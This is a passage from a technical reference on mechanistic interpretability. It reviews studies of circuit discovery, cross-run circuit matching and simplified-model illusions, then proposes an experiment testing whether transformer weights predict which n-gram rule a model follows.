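Discovery methods can also merge two mechanisms into one circuit. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) showed this with Llama-3.1-8B and a dataset of half addition problems and half questions about which object was in which box. Faithfulness here is the share of the model's preference for the right answer that the circuit recovers. It can be negative if the circuit does worse than no circuit at all.

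| prompts used to find the circuit | faithfulness on addition | faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit seems excellent on both tasks, but 70% of its connections came from only one of the two separate circuits. A high score doesn't show that the model has a single mechanism for the dataset.

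Rai and colleagues also compared variants of the same task, such as sentences with two or three people. They tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did.

The 86 one-way results are hard to interpret. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also found one-way transfer in Pythia-1.4B. Circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, while circuits for more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones, apparently because the circuits for rarer words were larger. Rai and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, but a harder variant could still need connections that an easier one doesn't. The seven pairs with no transfer are better evidence of separate mechanisms.

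To solve this, they cluster prompts with similar connection scores before searching for circuits. In all seven pairs, the clusters largely separated the two variants, and in four of them the clusters' circuits clearly worked on different variants. With random groups, the circuits did so in two of the seven pairs. For the remaining pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

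For n-grams, one could instead group contexts by the rule that fits best, leaving out contexts where several rules fit almost equally well. One group might contain contexts where the best rule uses only the last token, and another might contain those where the best rule skips a token. If each group's circuit also worked on the other group, the two rules would probably describe different outputs of one mechanism, such as a mixture with variable weights. If neither circuit worked on the other group, that would be evidence that the model has a separate mechanism for each rule.

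### Finding the same circuit in another training run

A result from one trained model may be specific to that model. Checking whether it holds in another model requires a way to recognize the same circuit there. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests that circuits in different models can correspond in function, time of development, position, connections to other components, or location in weight space.

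Trott examined attention to the previous token in nine training runs for each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. This attention generally emerged at around step 1,000 and developed similarly across runs, but the heads where it was strongest varied more in position. A researcher repeating an ablation in another run therefore has to look for a head with the same function, rather than the same layer and number. Trott measured only attention patterns, which are not enough to establish a head's function.

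In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare models without matching their parts. They create variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact. If two models use the same algorithm, a model's internal representations should be about as similar to the other model's as to its own variants'. The score is 1 if neither is consistently more similar and 0 if the model's own variants always are.

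The score was calibrated on hand-built transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10. Four algorithms that sort the list averaged 0.43 when compared with each other and 0.01 when compared with two algorithms based on counting. On a name-completion task, the average was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. The test could show whether two training runs combine n-grams in the same way before anyone knows how either run combines them. However, it requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so if the circuit is unreliable, the score would be too.

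### Stand-ins that fit only familiar text

An n-gram rule is a simplified stand-in for part of a transformer, and researchers judge it by how well it fits text similar to the training data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that a simplified model's good fit on familiar data may not carry over to new data. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 20 kinds of brackets, nested up to ten deep, then simplified the attention in the second layer. Reducing its query and key vectors to four dimensions hardly changed the predictions on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original models were still almost always right, but the simplified versions often made different predictions.

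Another simplification had the opposite problem. When Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to its highest-scoring position, the simplified model closely matched the original in most tests. But on brackets nested more deeply than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better, so someone who trusted the simplified model would have overestimated the original.

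The researchers also trained four-layer models on Java functions and tested them on three other programming languages. Simplified attention heads matched the original models less well on the unfamiliar languages, especially for words that had already appeared in the same function. The match was worst for a head that behaved like an induction head. Simplifying this head preserved 75% of the correct predictions for repeated words in Java, but as few as 61% in another language, possibly because the simplification keeps the features that vary most in familiar text, while copying correctly in other languages depends on weaker features.

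Nguyen tested his rules on new stories, but these were the same kind as the training stories. If the model has learned which activities suit which characters, the rule "loved to" might match its predictions in most stories and still promote "play" when the character is a fish and the model predicts "swim". The model may also have learned a word pair only in familiar contexts and fail to use it in a strange sentence, where a rule based on corpus counts would still predict it. Choosing a new optimal rule for every prediction could hide both mismatches, because another rule might happen to fit. A fairer test would choose one rule using ordinary stories and then measure how far its predictions are from the model's on unusual ones.

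The tools for finding circuits have a similar weakness, which Barez and colleagues call the proxy fidelity problem. A sparse autoencoder or transcoder may reproduce a model's activations through different internal steps. This proxy can contain features and circuits that the model lacks, and a mechanism missing from the proxy may still exist in the model.

Among other remedies, Barez and colleagues suggest interchange interventions, a form of activation patching that compares the result with what the proposed mechanism predicts. If a feature represents "the" two places back, copying it from "the sleepy dog" into "my sleepy dog" should shift the prediction from P(w | my ∗ dog) towards P(w | the ∗ dog). The shift has to occur in the original model, not just in the transcoder. They also suggest training proxies to pass such tests. Another option is to derive a limit on how much the internal computations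 can differ when the proxy reproduces the activations to a given accuracy.

### A proposed experiment on competing rules

The following experiment is this reference's own proposal, and none of the studies above ran it. It would test whether a circuit computes the rule +∗+, as in "the ∗ dog", and whether the weights determine when this rule overrides the suffix rule ++, as in "sleepy dog".

Researchers would train ten two-layer transformers on TinyStories, each with a different random initialization and data order. Nguyen's n-gram counts cover this corpus, which is also small enough to recount if the tokenizer changes. The researchers would develop the method on five models and test it on the other five.

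The next step is to find three-token contexts in held-out stories where the two rules' predictions differ by a variational distance of at least 0.5. Both patterns should occur at least 100 times in the training data, but the exact three-token sequence should occur at most five times, so that the model has little opportunity to memorize it. The last token should not have appeared earlier in the story, because an induction head could copy what followed the earlier occurrence.

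With p for the model's prediction, q for that of +∗+ and r for that of ++, the score

s = d(p, r) / ( d(p, q) + d(p, r) )

is 1 if the model matches +∗+ exactly and 0 if it matches ++. The winner is +∗+ if s is above 0.5 and ++ if it is below. If the model is further than 0.4 from both rules, neither wins. The table uses the earlier invented figures for "the sleepy dog" and adds some for "sleepy dog" and for the ablated model.

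| prediction | slept | barked | ran | distance to "the ∗ dog" | distance to "sleepy dog" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rule "the ∗ dog" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |
| rule "sleepy dog" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| model | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| model without the circuit | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Before running the test models on these contexts, the researchers would forecast each winner from the weights. They would calculate how much attention "dog" gives to "the" and to "sleepy" in the first layer, with softmax taken over the whole story, and how much each word then changes the logits. A simple forecast is that +∗+ wins if "the" causes the larger change and ++ wins if "sleepy" does. They could refine this formula on the development models but would have to finalize it before the test.

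The forecasts must beat methods that ignore the weights, such as always choosing the more frequent winner or the rule with more occurrences. If +∗+ won in 60% of 1,000 independent contexts, always choosing it would be right 60% of the time, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Forecasts that were right 65% of the time would probably not be due to luck, but they would explain little. Reaching a target of 80%, set in advance, would be more convincing.

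The most informative contexts are those where different training runs follow different rules. All the models learn from the same stories, so the corpus counts can't explain the difference. If the forecasts are right about which rule each run follows, the weights must contain information about rule selection that the counts lack.

The researchers would then ablate the connections that carry the first word to the last position, replacing their values with those from a story in which that first word is different. They should extract the circuit several times and use only the connections found in most extractions. The ablation should bring s below 0.5 where +∗+ had won and change little where ++ had won. Ablating the connections for the middle word should have the reverse effect, moving predictions towards +∗+.

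Several controls are necessary:

- **Random parts.** The researchers would also ablate 100 random sets of connections, with the same number in each layer and similar effects on the size of the activations.
- **Other training runs.** They would repeat the test in all five test models, identifying the heads by function rather than position.
- **Altered text.** Replacing a word earlier in the story should rarely change the winner. Replacing "sleepy" with "hungry" should change it whenever the forecast does. The forecasts should also hold in stories with unusual characters or sentence structures.
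- **Altered training data.** In additional models, the researchers could exchange the words that follow "the ∗ dog" with those that follow "the ∗ cat". The circuit's contribution should then follow the new counts.
- **A known answer.** They should first try the whole procedure on artificial text in which a cue determines which of the two rules applies.

If forecasts from the weights did no better than those from the counts, the circuit would not explain rule selection, even if the ablations worked. If ablation moved the predictions away from both rules, the connections would carry more than information about the first word. A shift towards P(w | dog) would mean that the ablation had also removed the influence of the middle word. The proposed link would also fail if ablating random connections changed the selected rule equally often, or if the circuit's contribution stayed the same after the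 change in training data. A result that held in only one run, or only in ordinary stories, would support a much narrower claim.

An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret, since other heads may compensate. The researchers could repeat it with the remaining heads' attention held fixed, as Kamath and colleagues did. If +∗+ were still the best-matching rule, the model would have to get the first word by another route, and the proposed circuit would not be necessary for the rule.
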